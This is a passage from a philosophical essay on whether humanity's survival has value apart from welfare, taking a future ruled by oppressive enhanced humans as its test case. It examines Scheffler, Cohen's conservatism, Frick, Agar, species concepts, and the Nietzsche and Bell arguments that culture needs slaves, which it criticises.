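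Kolodny asks whether Scheffler's cases show a limit to our egoism. Scheffler says he would choose an earlier death over living on as the only human, but that choice may just reflect a horror of being alone. Scheffler credits Kolodny with a better version in which nobody is left alone, because you either die sooner while humanity continues or live to old age and everyone else dies when you do. Kolodny thinks we would see stronger reasons to choose humanity's survival over our own. But he also suggests that our concern for later generations may ultimately be egoistic, which would make sense if we want successors because our own work needs them.

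Altshuler raises a related problem. We chose our projects knowing that we would die, so our deaths don't undermine them. A fair comparison with the infertile world would be a race of immortals who suddenly found out they were mortal, and their projects would presumably collapse too. This weakens Scheffler's conclusion about egoism but not the conjecture itself, which Altshuler accepts.

### Whether it matters when humanity ends

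Jonathan Bennett, whose remark Knutzen builds on, presented his wish for the human story to continue as a personal preference with no general principle behind it. He wanted it to continue only if this didn't do too much harm, especially to human beings. A future in which enhanced rulers oppress everyone else might well fail that condition. Someone can also share Bennett's preference without thinking that people who lack it are mistaken.

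James Lenman doubts that extinction matters much from an impersonal point of view. Humanity will die out eventually, and whenever it does, some generation will see its projects cut short. As Handfield quotes him, it makes "no very obvious difference" when this happens. But Lenman thinks each generation has its own reasons to hope it isn't the last. He compares the last generation's dismay to that of a couple who had planned on children and find they can't have any.

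He also rejects the idea that our species would die young if it ended tomorrow, because humanity, unlike a person, has no normal lifespan. Whether today belongs to its childhood or its old age depends on how long it turns out to last. Handfield supports him by imagining two human histories, one in which a population the size of New York's lasts a fairly short time and one in which a population the size of Swindon's lasts much longer. For each life in one history there is an equally good life in the other. Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer history.

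This is a problem for anyone who thinks the human adventure is better simply for lasting longer. It is less of a problem for Knutzen's view that science is unfinished business, because a longer history could then be better by taking science further. Handfield considers a similar idea, that what matters is the highest level of achievement humanity ever reaches. He doesn't find it very plausible but says he can't refute it. If it were right, it would favour a future with enhanced humans over one without them, because cleverer people would probably get further in physics.

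The certainty of eventual extinction raises a difficulty for Scheffler too. If each generation's work gets its value from the next, the last generation's work has none, and so every earlier generation's work could lose its value as well. Scheffler says only that we need humanity to survive for a healthy and indefinitely long time after us, and he isn't sure we have a reason for setting the requirement there. Handfield likewise assumes that a substantial but finite period is enough.

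In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler gives four kinds of reason for caring about later people: love of humanity, an interest in the success of projects that need successors, the desire for valuable things to last, and reciprocity, since we and later generations depend on each other in different ways. He says all four depend on our existing values and attachments. That makes them poor support for the claim that a human future would be worth having whatever anyone thought of it. They also support conflicting conclusions about enhanced rule, because someone who loves humanity will care about the people being ruled as well as the laboratories.

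### Which projects would keep their point

Suppose a next generation does arrive, consisting of enhanced rulers and the unenhanced people they mistreat. The rulers pay for cancer research, appoint professors of history and fill the concert halls. Would this restore the confidence of someone who lost it when they imagined a future without people?

Scheffler comes close to this question in a footnote, where he asks whether we want to be survived by humans or by whoever shares our values, and he thinks both matter. We want human successors even though we know their values will change in ways we would dislike. A new species might be some consolation, but probably not as good. Enhanced rulers would be human, and they would share our interest in proofs and quartets but not our belief in fair treatment. The answer is clearer on Shiffrin's account, which considers why people abandon a value. We have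 little to despair about if a later generation drops a musical style for one it likes better, but a ruling class that drops equal treatment because nobody can enforce it does so for a bad reason.

Cancer research would lose the most in this future, because its main purpose is to prevent suffering and early death. The children GeneSmith hoped for would be unusually healthy, so most of the people who needed a cure might be unenhanced. If a treatment could save 1,000 people a year and the rulers' clinics turned away 950 of them, the research would serve only a twentieth of its purpose, measured in lives. The same laboratories could keep publishing for centuries without raising that fraction.

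Cancer research isn't quite as pointless here as in the infertile world, though. Understanding how tumours grow may be valuable for its own sake, and Timmerman leaves room for the view that such difficult work has value apart from helping patients. A later and better government could also open the clinics, whereas a researcher who finds a cure in the infertile world can't hope for one.

Number theory is different, because a proof about prime numbers doesn't have to help anybody. Wolf and Frankfurt could say that it would be worth finding even if humanity were about to end. Scheffler is less certain about the value of intellectual work if no one came after us, but his doubt is about work that has no place in an ongoing history, and enhanced rulers would provide one. They might be a mathematician's best readers, unless they found her work too easy to be worth keeping. Number theory can still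 contribute to harm, because modern encryption relies on it and a police state could use encryption to hide what it does.

History and music fall in between. A historian of Bulgaria's wars needs readers, and enhanced humans could be those readers. But if she wrote the book so that Bulgarian villagers would know what had happened to their families, she needs those villagers' descendants to be able to read it. A quartet written for tonight's audience is like Alice's sculpture in that nothing that happens in the next century makes it worse. A composer who writes for her town's choir, hoping the choir will last, loses something if the rulers break up the town, even if they perform her music beautifully elsewhere.

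The first premise of the argument for enhanced rule lists science, law, art and social life together, but they depend on beneficiaries to very different degrees. Number theory hardly depends on them, but law mostly does. Someone who spends her life reforming courts so that people get justice has failed if the courts later serve only the rulers, even if their legal doctrine keeps some final value.

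Some projects may also lose their point because of what they do to people. Timmerman's principle is that a project is more meaningful the more it benefits beings who matter morally. He leaves open whether a project that requires immoral acts can be meaningful. Someone who thinks it can't will favour the conditional reading of continuity, at least for projects that depend on harming people.

### From despair to final value

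Scheffler's cases might seem to support premise 1 directly. We would despair if nobody came after us, seemingly because something of great value would be lost. Nobody in the infertile world dies early, so that value apparently can't be anyone's welfare, and therefore a human future has final value.

The step about welfare is the weakest. The infertile world rules out concern for victims, but it also lacks all the happy people who would otherwise have lived. Timmerman points out that someone who thinks only experiences are good could still be horrified, because the world will contain less good than they had expected. Cholbi (2015) likewise argues in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* that people who reject Scheffler's whole picture of valuing have equally strong moral reasons to want humanity to continue. The equal-welfare test requires two inhabited futures, so it can't be run with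 an empty world.

Valuing something also does not show that it has value. In the 3:AM Magazine interview *death afterlife justice and value*, Scheffler said that he had tried to say only what it is for a person to value something, not what value is. On his account, valuing something includes believing that it is valuable, so people who despaired at the end of humanity would believe they were losing something valuable, but that belief could be false. Frankfurt suspects that natural selection gave us the desire for our species to continue. Altshuler thinks that our concern for later people is really a concern for a kind of personal survival. If either suggestion explains the despair, the despair is weak evidence that a human future has final value, though neither suggestion shows that it lacks such value.

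Even if our work would have no value without people to come after us, it wouldn't follow that their future would be good. Similarly, writing a letter is pointless if nobody will ever receive it, but we can't infer from this whether the recipient has a good life or treats other people decently.

The same method can also count against enhanced rule. If dismay at an empty future is evidence that continuity has value, then the dismay many people would presumably also feel at a future of oppression is evidence against that future. A cancer researcher might lose heart as completely on learning that the rulers would withhold her cure from nearly everyone who needed it as on learning that there would be no more people, but a number theorist might find oppression less discouraging than extinction. Their reactions differ because their projects do, so we can't infer from them a single value for the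 future as a whole.

### Wanting a future that would be better avoided

In *A good exit*, Handfield uses a simple model to show how a generation's own reasons to continue the species can conflict with the impartial reasons to end it. He divides the wellbeing of a generation into private goods, which it produces and enjoys itself, and shared goods, which it gets when later generations carry on its projects. If there are n generations in all, the wellbeing of generation i is

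w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n),

where p_i stands for its private goods and s_i(n) for its shared goods. Shared goods require cultural continuity. If aliens with no connection to us happened to make the discoveries we had hoped our descendants would make, it would do nothing for our wellbeing.

Suppose our private goods come to 50. If we are the last generation, we get no shared goods and stay at 50. If enhanced rulers take our science further, we gain 10 and end up with 60. The rulers' own lives are worth 20 in total and their subjects' lives −80. If we just add these up, the new generation makes things worse by 50 (10 + 20 − 80 = −50), but we are 10 better off. We would then have a reason to want this future even though it would be better if it never happened.

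But the 10 units are part of our welfare, so a welfarist can accept everything in the example, including the value of carrying on our science. The example therefore doesn't show that continuity has any value apart from people's welfare.

Handfield also suggests that if our descendants commit vicious injustices, the disgrace may reduce the value of our own lives. If it lowers that value by 15, we are 5 worse off overall and no longer have even a selfish reason to want enhanced rule. Now suppose there are many more rulers, whose lives are worth 90 in total, and fewer subjects, whose lives are worth −20. The total is then 65 higher, although we are still 5 worse off. Handfield thinks a future that is better in total but worse for us in this way is unlikely, because a generation whose practices we hated that much might hardly count as our cultural descendants. But enhanced rulers who cited our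 precedents and extended our physics would surely count, and we could still hate what they did.

Adding up lives in this way goes beyond what Handfield assumes. He relies on two cautious principles: it is better for a population to exist if everyone in it is sufficiently well off, and worse if everyone is sufficiently badly off. Enhanced rule has people of both kinds, so neither principle applies to it.

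His main example of a future better avoided is also much further away. In about five billion years the Sun will swell and engulf the Earth, and even if people move elsewhere, other stars will eventually fail too. At some point nothing will be able to make later lives worth living, and only ending the species will prevent wretched ones. He grants that while lives can still be improved, bad prospects are a reason to improve them, not a reason for extinction. The subjects of enhanced rulers are wretched because of how other people treat them, so until those rulers become impossible to remove, the impartial reasons favour ending the regime and keeping the species.

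## Keeping what exists when humanity itself changes

Most reasons for keeping the human species concern what people may still achieve or how well they may live. The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) gives a different kind of reason in *Rescuing conservatism*, which defends a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. If humanity is worth keeping for this reason, it matters whether enhanced humans would continue humanity or replace it.

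### The college and the better institute

Cohen used the example of All Souls, an Oxford college with no undergraduates, where he was a fellow. If a benefactor offered to close All Souls and spend its money on a new institute that would produce slightly better scholarship, anyone who valued the college only for its scholarship should accept. On Cohen's view, the exchange would still involve a loss, because the college itself would be gone.

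Cohen describes two ways of valuing something beyond the amount or type of value it has. One is to value it as the particular valuable thing it is, as a historian with no link to Oxford might value All Souls. The other is to value it because of a special relation to it, as a fellow who has dined there for thirty years might. He adds, more briefly, that we must accept some things as given. Valuing humanity because it is ours comes close to Panickssery's preference for her own kind, and gives no one outside humanity a reason to value it. Valuing humanity as a particular thing is more useful to someone defending premise 1, because anyone could in principle value it that way.

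The bias has limits. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that includes the essay, calls the bias "non-absolute". Let v be the value of the existing thing, x the value of its replacement and k the extra weight given to the existing thing. We should keep what we have as long as x < v + k. If v is 100 and k is 15, a replacement worth 110 isn't good enough, but one worth 130 is.

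Cohen declined to say how large k should be. In a passage from an earlier draft, he compared philosophers like himself to cooks who care more about what goes into a cake than about the proportions. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, objected that the relative weight of values is a philosophical question too, and that people who have to act will want an answer. Tom Hurka partly defended Cohen in the comments, saying that philosophers do compare values in a general way, for instance equality with utility, but may be no better than anyone else at exact comparisons. Fanciullo's question about how much value continuity has therefore comes up here too, because without some idea of k, we can't tell how much the survival of old institutions would make up for.

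One can also accept Cohen's judgments about cases but explain them differently. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the fact that people become attached to valuable things, and even to fairly neutral ones. Breaking an attachment is painful, which is a reason to favour something a person is attached to over something nobody is attached to. This reason seems to be about welfare. If it is the only reason, enhanced rulers would have reason to keep the old courts and theatres only while people who loved them were still alive.

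*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) offers an explanation more helpful to premise 1. Consequentialists judge acts by how good their outcomes are, and they can count historical significance as a source of final value. All Souls, with its centuries of history, would then be better than the institute. On this account, an old legal tradition would make the future better regardless of who was attached to it. The paper grants, however, that we may still seem to have stronger reasons to preserve historically significant things than to create more value.

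### Keeping institutions that do harm

Cohen's conservatism is about keeping things that have value, and he thought injustice has none. He could therefore oppose changes to his college and still want a far more equal society. His view gives no reason to keep a law that bars unenhanced people from giving evidence, however old the law is.

Cohen's exception can apply to one part of an institution without applying to the rest. Suppose a court in a society ruled by enhanced humans has a subtle body of contract law, but also voids any contract an unenhanced person signs without a patron. The exception covers that rule, but it doesn't imply that the rest of the doctrine loses its value because the same judges apply both. Reformers would therefore have a reason to abolish the rule and keep the court. This is compatible with the additive reading, on which the doctrine has its value and the injustice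 counts separately. A tribunal that exists only to take land from unenhanced families is different, because removing the injustice would leave little to keep except some well-written judgments.

The exception is harder to apply when a valuable institution depends on income from harm. An anonymous commenter on Harry's post found it weird that Cohen praised his college's autonomy without mentioning surplus value, the Marxist term for what owners gain from other people's labour. Cohen had acknowledged in a footnote that the college's independence depends on its investments. If Marxists are right about where such income comes from, injustice helps fund the college, and the fellows couldn't remove it just by repealing a rule.

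Cohen evidently still thought the college worth keeping. Someone could say the same of a university whose income came from land its founders had taken from unenhanced people. But under Cohen's own exception, there is no reason to keep the arrangement that supplies the money. At most, his view supports finding the university another source of income. If there is no other source, Cohen gives a reason on each side but doesn't say how to weigh them.

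In *Existential Conservatism*, McPherson doubts that Cohen's commitments fit together. Cohen was a luck egalitarian, meaning roughly that he thought it unjust for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck. McPherson thinks this is at odds with appreciating the world as we find it. Nobody chooses their genes, for example, so a luck egalitarian seems to have a reason to even out unequal talents, perhaps by enhancement, while someone who accepts the given seems to have a reason to leave them alone. At first, neither would have to accept the gap between enhanced rulers and their subjects, since people would have created it recently. After several generations, it might seem as much a part of the given world as differences in height do now.

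### Frick on valuing humanity

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick contrasts his idea that humanity has final value with the rival idea that we should ensure its survival in order to maximize the number of happy lives.

The rival view, that more happy people are all that matters, oddly implies that it is no worse for many trillions of people to live at the same time and then die out than for the same number to live over a much longer period. Handfield accepted something similar about his two histories. Frick wants a reason to prolong humanity that isn't also a reason to make it more numerous at any one time. As Finneron-Burns quotes him, we can cherish, protect or savour a thing without wanting more instances of it. Someone who loves the Welsh language, for example, will want people to go on speaking it, but needn't want more languages to exist.

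People who share what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, the thought that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, can also accept Frick's idea. They can't say that extinction is bad because it prevents happy lives. But the intuition faces John Broome's "greediness objection", which Frick also discusses. On one version of neutrality, creating a person with a welfare of 6 changes the value of the world by somewhere between −4 and +6, with no exact figure in between, so the world is neither better nor worse. If creating this person also lowers existing people's welfare by 3, the change runs from −7 to +3. The world is again neither better nor worse, even though the only part of the change that wasn't neutral was a harm. The founders of an enhanced ruling class could use this result to deny that their project made things worse. That seems to me a fault in this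 version of neutrality rather than a defence of the founders.

Frick values humanity partly for its capacities for language and rational thought, its sensitivity to moral reasons, its sense of history, and its art and science. He thinks this value gives us a reason to ensure that humanity survives in a flourishing state, not that it "grimly soldiers on". Enhanced rulers might surpass us in all of these capacities except sensitivity to moral reasons. But past tyrants also lacked that sensitivity, and we still count them as part of humanity.

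Finneron-Burns points out a difficulty in treating humanity like a monument. We can respect the Great Sphinx without building another, but humans die, so humanity continues only if there are new humans. She thinks humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees grow. If it were like a monument, Frick's view would allow us to respect the value of humans while letting them die out. He has told her that he doesn't intend this.

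Her comparison also applies to enhancement. If a forester plants a spruce wherever an oak falls, the oak forest will eventually be gone, even though the site always had trees. If the forester plants oaks bred to resist disease instead, most people would say the forest had survived. Enhanced humans might be like the spruces or like the hardier oaks.

If humanity's capacities were all that mattered, replacing humans with more capable beings would simply be an improvement. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, sets out an argument of this kind. It builds on Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, that prospective parents should have the children with the best prospects of the best life. If we apply this principle to the whole species, and posthuman lives would be the best ones, we should aim to create posthumans, and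 our own extinction might even be in their interests. Rueda argues, however, that a full-scale programme of this sort would be a mistake.

Someone who combines Frick with Cohen can answer that we should keep humanity itself, even though its capacities explain why it is worth keeping. People may love a friend for her wit without wanting to exchange her for somebody wittier. The answer gives a good reason not to replace humanity with a slightly better successor. But Savulescu has "vastly superior lives" in mind, and a bias toward what already exists, if it is not absolute, may not be strong enough to justify refusing those.

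### Agar and the charge of circularity

Nicholas Agar argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that we should reject radical enhancement, by which he means raising important human abilities far beyond what is currently possible. According to Falao's master's thesis on the book, *From Humanity to Posthumanity* (2016), Agar fears that radical enhancement would alienate people from themselves, from the people they loved and from experiences that are very valuable to humans.

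This rests on a view Agar calls species relativism. Gyngell (2012), in *Enhancing the Species*, explains it as the view that experiences which members of one species properly value may lack value for members of another. Our experience of Bach depends partly on our present level of cognitive ability, and a being with radically different abilities would experience the music differently. The same goes for falling in love, laughing with friends or running a marathon. If Agar is right, concert halls could stay full under the rule of enhanced humans even though the experience that made us value them had disappeared.

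Falao objects that the argument is circular. He argues that being human doesn't require anyone to stay human, and asks why we should preserve our present state when our ancestors passed through many earlier ones. He also doubts that we know what being human is, since someone with many implants and artificial limbs could still be genetically identical to us.

The objection succeeds against anyone who says that we should keep the human condition just because it is our current condition. Cohen avoids this circularity because he wants to keep things that exist and are valuable, even if they aren't ideal. All Souls, for example, doesn't have to be the best possible college. Agar could borrow this defence, but he would then have to show that human experiences are valuable. Species relativism lets him say only that they are valuable for humans, which gives posthumans no reason to regret losing them.

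Gyngell reports another objection to species relativism, which implies that if our species were now just like chimpanzees and had the chance to become human, we would have no reason to take it. Yet many people think that human experiences are objectively better than those of chimpanzees. A conservative like Cohen can say that the apes would have some reason to stay as they were and a much stronger reason to change, but a strict species relativist can't, because that answer compares the value of lives across species.

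Falao thinks Agar could accept gradual enhancement over many generations. Presumably parents would then recognize themselves in their children, and nobody would suddenly become a stranger to their own family. Cohen's bias can give the opposite result. Suppose k is 15, each of five generations is worth 10 more than the one before, and each counts as a replacement for the last. The bias then counts against all five steps but would allow a single jump of 50 to the same end point, which Agar's worry is a reason to oppose.

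The most plausible solution is to deny that gradual change is replacement. A college that changes one of its statutes every few years is still the same college, and a conservative can be fond of it throughout. But if gradual change and replacement would lead to the same beings in the end, we still need to know whether those beings are part of the humanity we set out to keep.

### Species and lineages

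Whether enhanced humans would still belong to our species depends on the definition of a species, and scientists use at least 26. Gyngell considers two common ones. On the biological species concept, a species consists of populations that can interbreed with each other but not with outsiders. Our species would then be extinct once nobody alive could have children with people like us. Agar thinks the barrier could be psychological, since enhanced and unenhanced people might have such different interests that neither saw the other as potential mates. This test for extinction seems far too easy to satisfy, because aristocrats have often refused to marry peasants without becoming a separate species. A physical barrier to having children together would be better evidence of extinction.

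Under the evolutionary species concept, a species is a lineage of ancestors and descendants that keeps its identity separate from other lineages. Humans could change enormously and still survive as a species, provided the line of descent was unbroken. This criterion is the most favourable to the claim that enhanced humans would continue humanity. But it gives almost no support to premise 2, because rulers who had burned every library would still belong to the lineage.

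The lineage view also implies that when one lineage splits into two, the original species may count as extinct even if nobody has died. An enhanced ruling class that stopped having children with its subjects could eventually cause such a split. Gyngell sets these cases aside because he values the lineage mainly for keeping persons, meaning rational and self-aware beings, in existence, and both branches would contain persons. That seems sensible, because if humanity could end in this sense without changing anyone's life or work, its survival in the same sense can hardly be what people care about.

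Gyngell mainly worries that enhancement could put the lineage itself at risk. Before the Industrial Revolution, most peppered moths in England were pale and hard to see against light-coloured bark, and birds were more likely to eat the dark ones. Turning every dark moth pale would have improved each one's chances of survival. But when soot blackened the trees, the population adapted because some moths were dark. Similarly, if all parents chose the same advantages for their children, humanity could become less able to cope with a new disease.

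He adds that cultural variation probably matters more than genetic variation in helping humans adapt. A ruling class that imposed one way of life on everyone might therefore do more damage than one that shared the same few genes. This is a good but instrumental reason to keep unenhanced people's traditions going.

### Klein and Caplan on historical coherence

A lineage can survive while its members lose any understanding of their ancestors. The economist Dan Klein feared that designer babies would cost people their sense of "historical coherence", and his fellow economist Bryan Caplan answered him point by point on Econlib in May 2015. Klein thought that someone watching an old video of Mike Tyson a century from now would need to be told that people had once found him menacing. He expected every hero from Achilles to Rafael Nadal to be foreign to people who no longer judged by our standards.

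Klein thought that wisdom and virtue would suffer too. People might see the wise as a specialized breed rather than as examples to follow. Since everyone would expect standards to change again soon, each generation would be cut off from its successors as well as its ancestors. He also feared that people would feel less sympathy for one another and that this would make moral life shallower.

Caplan replied that economic growth since 1900 had already weakened our connection with the past, and that this was a good thing because the past was awful. He thought most people have almost no sense of historical coherence to lose. He also did not believe that parents would select against sympathy, since kindness is one of the main things they try to teach their children.

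The comparison with economic growth is only partly convincing. A modern office worker is much richer than anyone in Homer's audience but has roughly the same body, and so can still tell that Achilles is strong. On the other hand, people can admire achievements that others have since surpassed. Roger Bannister ran a mile in under four minutes in 1954, and he is still famous even though many runners have been faster. But those runners had to train for years. If ordinary ten-year-olds could run that fast without training, they might not understand why people admired Bannister without a historical explanation.

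So Klein is probably right that people would lose something through strong enhancement, but that loss may not be separate from welfare. He calls historical coherence a dimension of "human meaning", and a life with less meaning may be a worse life for the person who lives it. Someone defending premise 1 must also claim that coherence is worth having even if nobody is worse off without it, and neither economist argues for that. Caplan's best example also counts against valuing coherence too highly. China has changed so much since the Maoist communes that it is hard to recognize, and few people would want to change it back.

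### Hoel's Shakespeare test

Erik Hoel makes a much stronger claim in The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, arguing that whether we should give the future moral weight depends on whether we would recognize it as human. He treats this as an axiom, but he also gives reasons for it. He holds that humanness is good in itself, apart from happiness, and thinks this is why *Brave New World* describes a dystopia even though its drugged citizens are happy. He also argues that our ethics would not apply to beings too unlike us. For example, murder might mean nothing to a digital mind that could make endless copies of itself.

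These two thoughts are hard to reconcile. If we can't judge inhuman societies, we can't call them worse than our own, yet Hoel describes several of them as horrors. The second thought also has little force in the scenario of enhanced rule, because the people being ruled are ordinary humans. We would understand what it meant for the rulers to drive a family off its land, however strange they became.

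Hoel makes "human" a little more definite by asking whether a future civilization still reflects aspects of Shakespeare's work and can still appreciate him. He expects genetically enhanced people to fail this test. Rich parents would choose intelligence, athletic ability and leadership, and their children would grow up to think of Shakespeare as just another Neanderthal.

Hoel supports the prediction with evolutionary theory. In the usual account, a gene for helping others spreads when rb > c, where r is how closely related the helper is to those who benefit, b is the benefit to them and c is the cost to the helper. Some biologists add a term, Be, for the benefit to the group, which makes the condition rb + Be > c. If r is 0.5, b is 2 and c is 1.5, the gene fails the first condition because rb is only 1. If Be is 1, the gene meets the second condition because the total rises to 2. He thinks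 parents designing a child would ignore the benefit to the group and so choose against such genes.

Caplan's remark about kindness is the obvious reply, since many parents want a kind child and not just a successful one. One of Caplan's readers raised a more modest version of Hoel's worry. The reader thought most parents wouldn't choose a very aggressive son, but almost all would choose one somewhat more aggressive than the median, to give him a better chance of becoming the boss and attracting women. Each choice would be understandable, but together they would make society nastier. I find this more believable than a generation of sociopaths, though nobody in either discussion has data on what parents would choose.

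Rulers could also pass the Shakespeare test and still be terrible. Shakespeare often wrote about tyrants, and an enhanced usurper who had murdered his nephews would recognize much in *Richard III*. We may be able to use the test to judge whether a future is human, but cruelty could be much of what makes it human.

### A town choir over five generations

Suppose a town choir has sung Bach's *St Matthew Passion* every Good Friday for a century, and enhancement then changes the town's leading families over five generations.

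| Generation | What changes | Criterion that finds a break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Enhanced children are healthier and have perfect pitch. They sing alongside everyone else. | None |
| 2 | They learn the whole score in an afternoon. Recordings of great singers of the past no longer impress them. | Klein's historical coherence |
| 3 | They follow every voice at once without effort. The music now sounds to them like a nursery rhyme, though they are fond of it. | Agar's shared experience |
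| 4 | They close the choir and found a better one for enhanced singers only. They no longer marry outsiders. | Cohen's particular valuing; interbreeding, if a psychological barrier is enough |
| 5 | They can't have children with unenhanced people. The grief and betrayal in the *Passion* mean nothing to them, but their composers still build on its harmony. | Interbreeding, on any version; the strict lineage view; Hoel's test, with Bach in place of Shakespeare |

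On Gyngell's looser lineage view, there is no break. If continuity means inheriting, understanding and developing a body of work, it lasts at least until the fourth generation. Whether it lasts into the fifth depends on what understanding requires. That generation's composers know more about Bach's harmony than any musician alive today, but they can't hear what the music is about. Continuity would be easier to maintain in mathematics, because a proof remains valid even if the fifth generation finds it obvious.

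The order could easily be different. If the third generation had closed the choir, the break by Cohen's criterion would have come sooner, and if enhancement had left hearing alone, there might never have been a break by Agar's. More importantly, none of these criteria directly concerns how people treat each other. The breaks in the second and third generations do no obvious harm. In the fourth, the enhanced families shut their neighbours out, but it counts as a break by Cohen's criterion because the old choir closes. If they had kept the old choir, with its name and its library of scores, but expelled the unenhanced singers, a conservative might well have said that the institution survived, even though the expelled singers would have lost just as much.

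They could also go on singing. Suppose they rent a hall and perform the *Passion* there every Good Friday, less well than the enhanced choir could but with full understanding. The tradition then passes every test in the table, because the people the rulers excluded have kept it alive. Enhanced rule would have contributed to its survival only by leaving them alone. If the rulers later took the hall as well, that act would both wrong the singers and break the tradition. At most, the rulers could replace it with music that grew out of Bach but that nobody in the hall could follow.

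## A slave-owning society with great art and science

The enhanced families who closed the town choir could have sung just as well without shutting their neighbours out. Classical Athens is a harder case, because its culture and its worst injustice seem to have been connected. In the fifth century BC, Sophocles and Euripides wrote for the Athenian theatre, Socrates questioned people in the marketplace and the city built the Parthenon. Slaves may have made up a quarter of the population or more, though estimates vary widely. Many dug silver at Laurion, and Xenophon reports that the general Nicias hired out a thousand of his slaves to work in the mines. An ancient biography of Sophocles suggests that his father owned slaves who were smiths or carpenters. If so, forced labour probably helped to pay for the playwright's education.

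Premise 3 says that harm to others does not remove the value of human projects. Classical Athens supports this premise only if its culture has some value that doesn't come from its effects on anyone's welfare, and slavery leaves that value in place. Hardly anyone wishes that Athens had never existed, but a welfarist can share that attitude for the sake of everyone who has read Sophocles over the past 2,400 years.

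### Nietzsche and Bell on the need for slaves

Friedrich Nietzsche argued in *The Greek State*, written in 1871 as the preface to a book he never wrote, that a great culture needs slavery. He claimed that bare existence has no value, so the labour that keeps people alive has no dignity. Art can make life seem worth something, but nobody can become an artist while struggling to survive. A few people must therefore be free from that struggle, which is possible only if the great majority work harder than their own needs require. In his account, the state, which began in conquest, holds the majority in place.

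Nietzsche acknowledged that the slaves didn't benefit. He thought the misery of working people would have to increase so that a few "Olympian men" could produce art. He called this a cruel-sounding truth and compared it to the vulture that gnawed at Prometheus's liver. He believed that a human being has dignity only as a tool of genius.

Scholars disagree about how much of this Nietzsche meant as politics. Church (2024), in *Nietzsche's Early Perfectionism*, grants that the essay emphatically endorses slavery and war, but argues that it also points to modern alternatives. Huddleston (2014), in *Consecration to Culture*, discusses Nietzsche's later claim that every enhancement of "man" needs slavery "in some sense or other". That qualification makes the claim easier to believe but less shocking, since "slavery" might then include any dull work done for someone else's benefit.

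Under the essay's assumptions, the slaves' welfare has almost no weight, so the art doesn't have to outweigh their suffering. Someone who thinks their suffering matters a great deal can't use this defence of premise 3.

The art critic Clive Bell gave a milder version in *Civilization* (1928). His models of civilization were Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BC, Renaissance Italy, and eighteenth-century France before the Revolution. According to Mahmoud Mahmoud's preface to his Arabic translation of the book, Bell thought that a civilized society needs a class who are free from work all their lives and show others how to live. Banfield, in *Art as a Place (or Time) for the Delight in What There Is*, quotes Bell's admission that such a class requires "the existence of slaves", whose surplus time and energy support it.

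Bell, however, values civilization only as a means to good states of mind, which he thinks are the only things good as ends. His defence of the leisured class is therefore close to the instrumental reading of continuity, though he also has a demanding view of which states of mind are good. He wants to keep that class out of government because he thinks power corrupts, so a leisured class of enhanced humans that also governed would not meet his conditions.

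The reviews were mixed. H. L. Mencken, in a review reposted on KRAB Archive's *Clive Bell* page, agreed that slaves were probably as necessary to civilization as men of genius. The Spectator's *What is Civilization?* (1928) complained that Bell offered most people only a little delight in their time off. Virginia Woolf, to whom Bell dedicated the book, said that his civilization turned out to be a lunch party at 50 Gordon Square. The London Review of Books' *Lunch in Gordon Square* takes its title from her remark.

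Woolf had already raised the problem in *To the Lighthouse* (1927). Mr Ramsay wonders whether the greatest good requires a slave class, and reflects that the liftman in the Tube is "an eternal necessity". He dislikes the thought, so he looks for a way to belittle Shakespeare. Banfield finds a third option, spreading leisure more widely, in Woolf and the economist John Maynard Keynes. People who earn their living could then enjoy art in their time off, and nobody would need a lifelong income from other people's labour. Bell himself hoped that machines would give everyone more free time, and Tube lifts no longer need a liftman.

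### Perfectionism without slaves

Nietzsche and Bell both rely on some form of perfectionism, which treats excellence in art, science or character as good in itself. In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka developed a systematic version, in which a good human life develops the capacities central to human nature, especially the use of reason in forming beliefs and in acting. Developing them is good even for someone who doesn't enjoy it, so a mathematician who hated every hour of work on a great proof would still have achieved something valuable.

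Perfectionism doesn't therefore justify slavery, because if everyone's development counts, we must weigh Sophocles' plays against all the abilities that Athenian slaves never had the chance to use. Suppose ten writers each reach an excellence of 90, while a thousand slaves who could have reached 30 stay at 5. The writers contribute 900, but slavery reduces the slaves' total by 25,000. To get a different result, Nietzsche needs the further principle, which Hurka calls maximax, that only the excellence of the best people counts. Hurka doesn't accept maximax, and he thinks perfectionism tends to favour a fairly equal distribution of resources.

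Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, came to perfectionism from a different problem. He wanted to avoid what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that ten billion people with excellent lives would be worse than some far larger population whose lives were barely worth living. In the larger population nobody suffers, but all anyone has is "muzak and potatoes". Parfit had found an argument that reaches this conclusion in small steps. In some of them, the best-off people lose a little while an equally large group of worse-off people gain much more. It seems hard to deny that this is an improvement.

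One could deny it by claiming that the condition of the best-off matters most, but Parfit thought this "Elitist View" was morally monstrous. He suggested looking instead at what is lost at each step. Suppose Mozart's music is lost in one step and Haydn's in the next, and later steps destroy Venice and then Verona. A perfectionist can say that a change is bad if it destroys one of the best things in life, even if it brings a great net benefit to the people it affects. This claim is most plausible for the early steps. By the end, the best thing left is a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, and nobody would refuse large benefits to the worst-off to save it.

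Parfit's best things are mostly experiences and activities, so they are normally part of somebody's welfare. Premise 1 depends on his further claim that we care about these things disappearing from the world, and not only about how much each life is worth to the person living it.

Parfit's perfectionism gives little help to a defender of slavery. He assumed that nobody in his imagined outcomes suffered greatly, and he rejected what he called the Nietzschean view, that preventing great suffering always matters less than preserving or creating the best things. A perfectionist of his kind could prefer an unequal society with Mozart to an equal one with only muzak, provided that the people at the bottom were merely missing out on benefits. Slaves in the silver mines suffered greatly, so this reasoning does not justify their enslavement.

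Parfit also doubted perfectionism itself. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak, so it is hard to see why the best music should be worth more than any amount of music that is almost as good. He admitted that it seemed to him "at times, crazy", but he couldn't see how else to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Rawls on the claims of excellence

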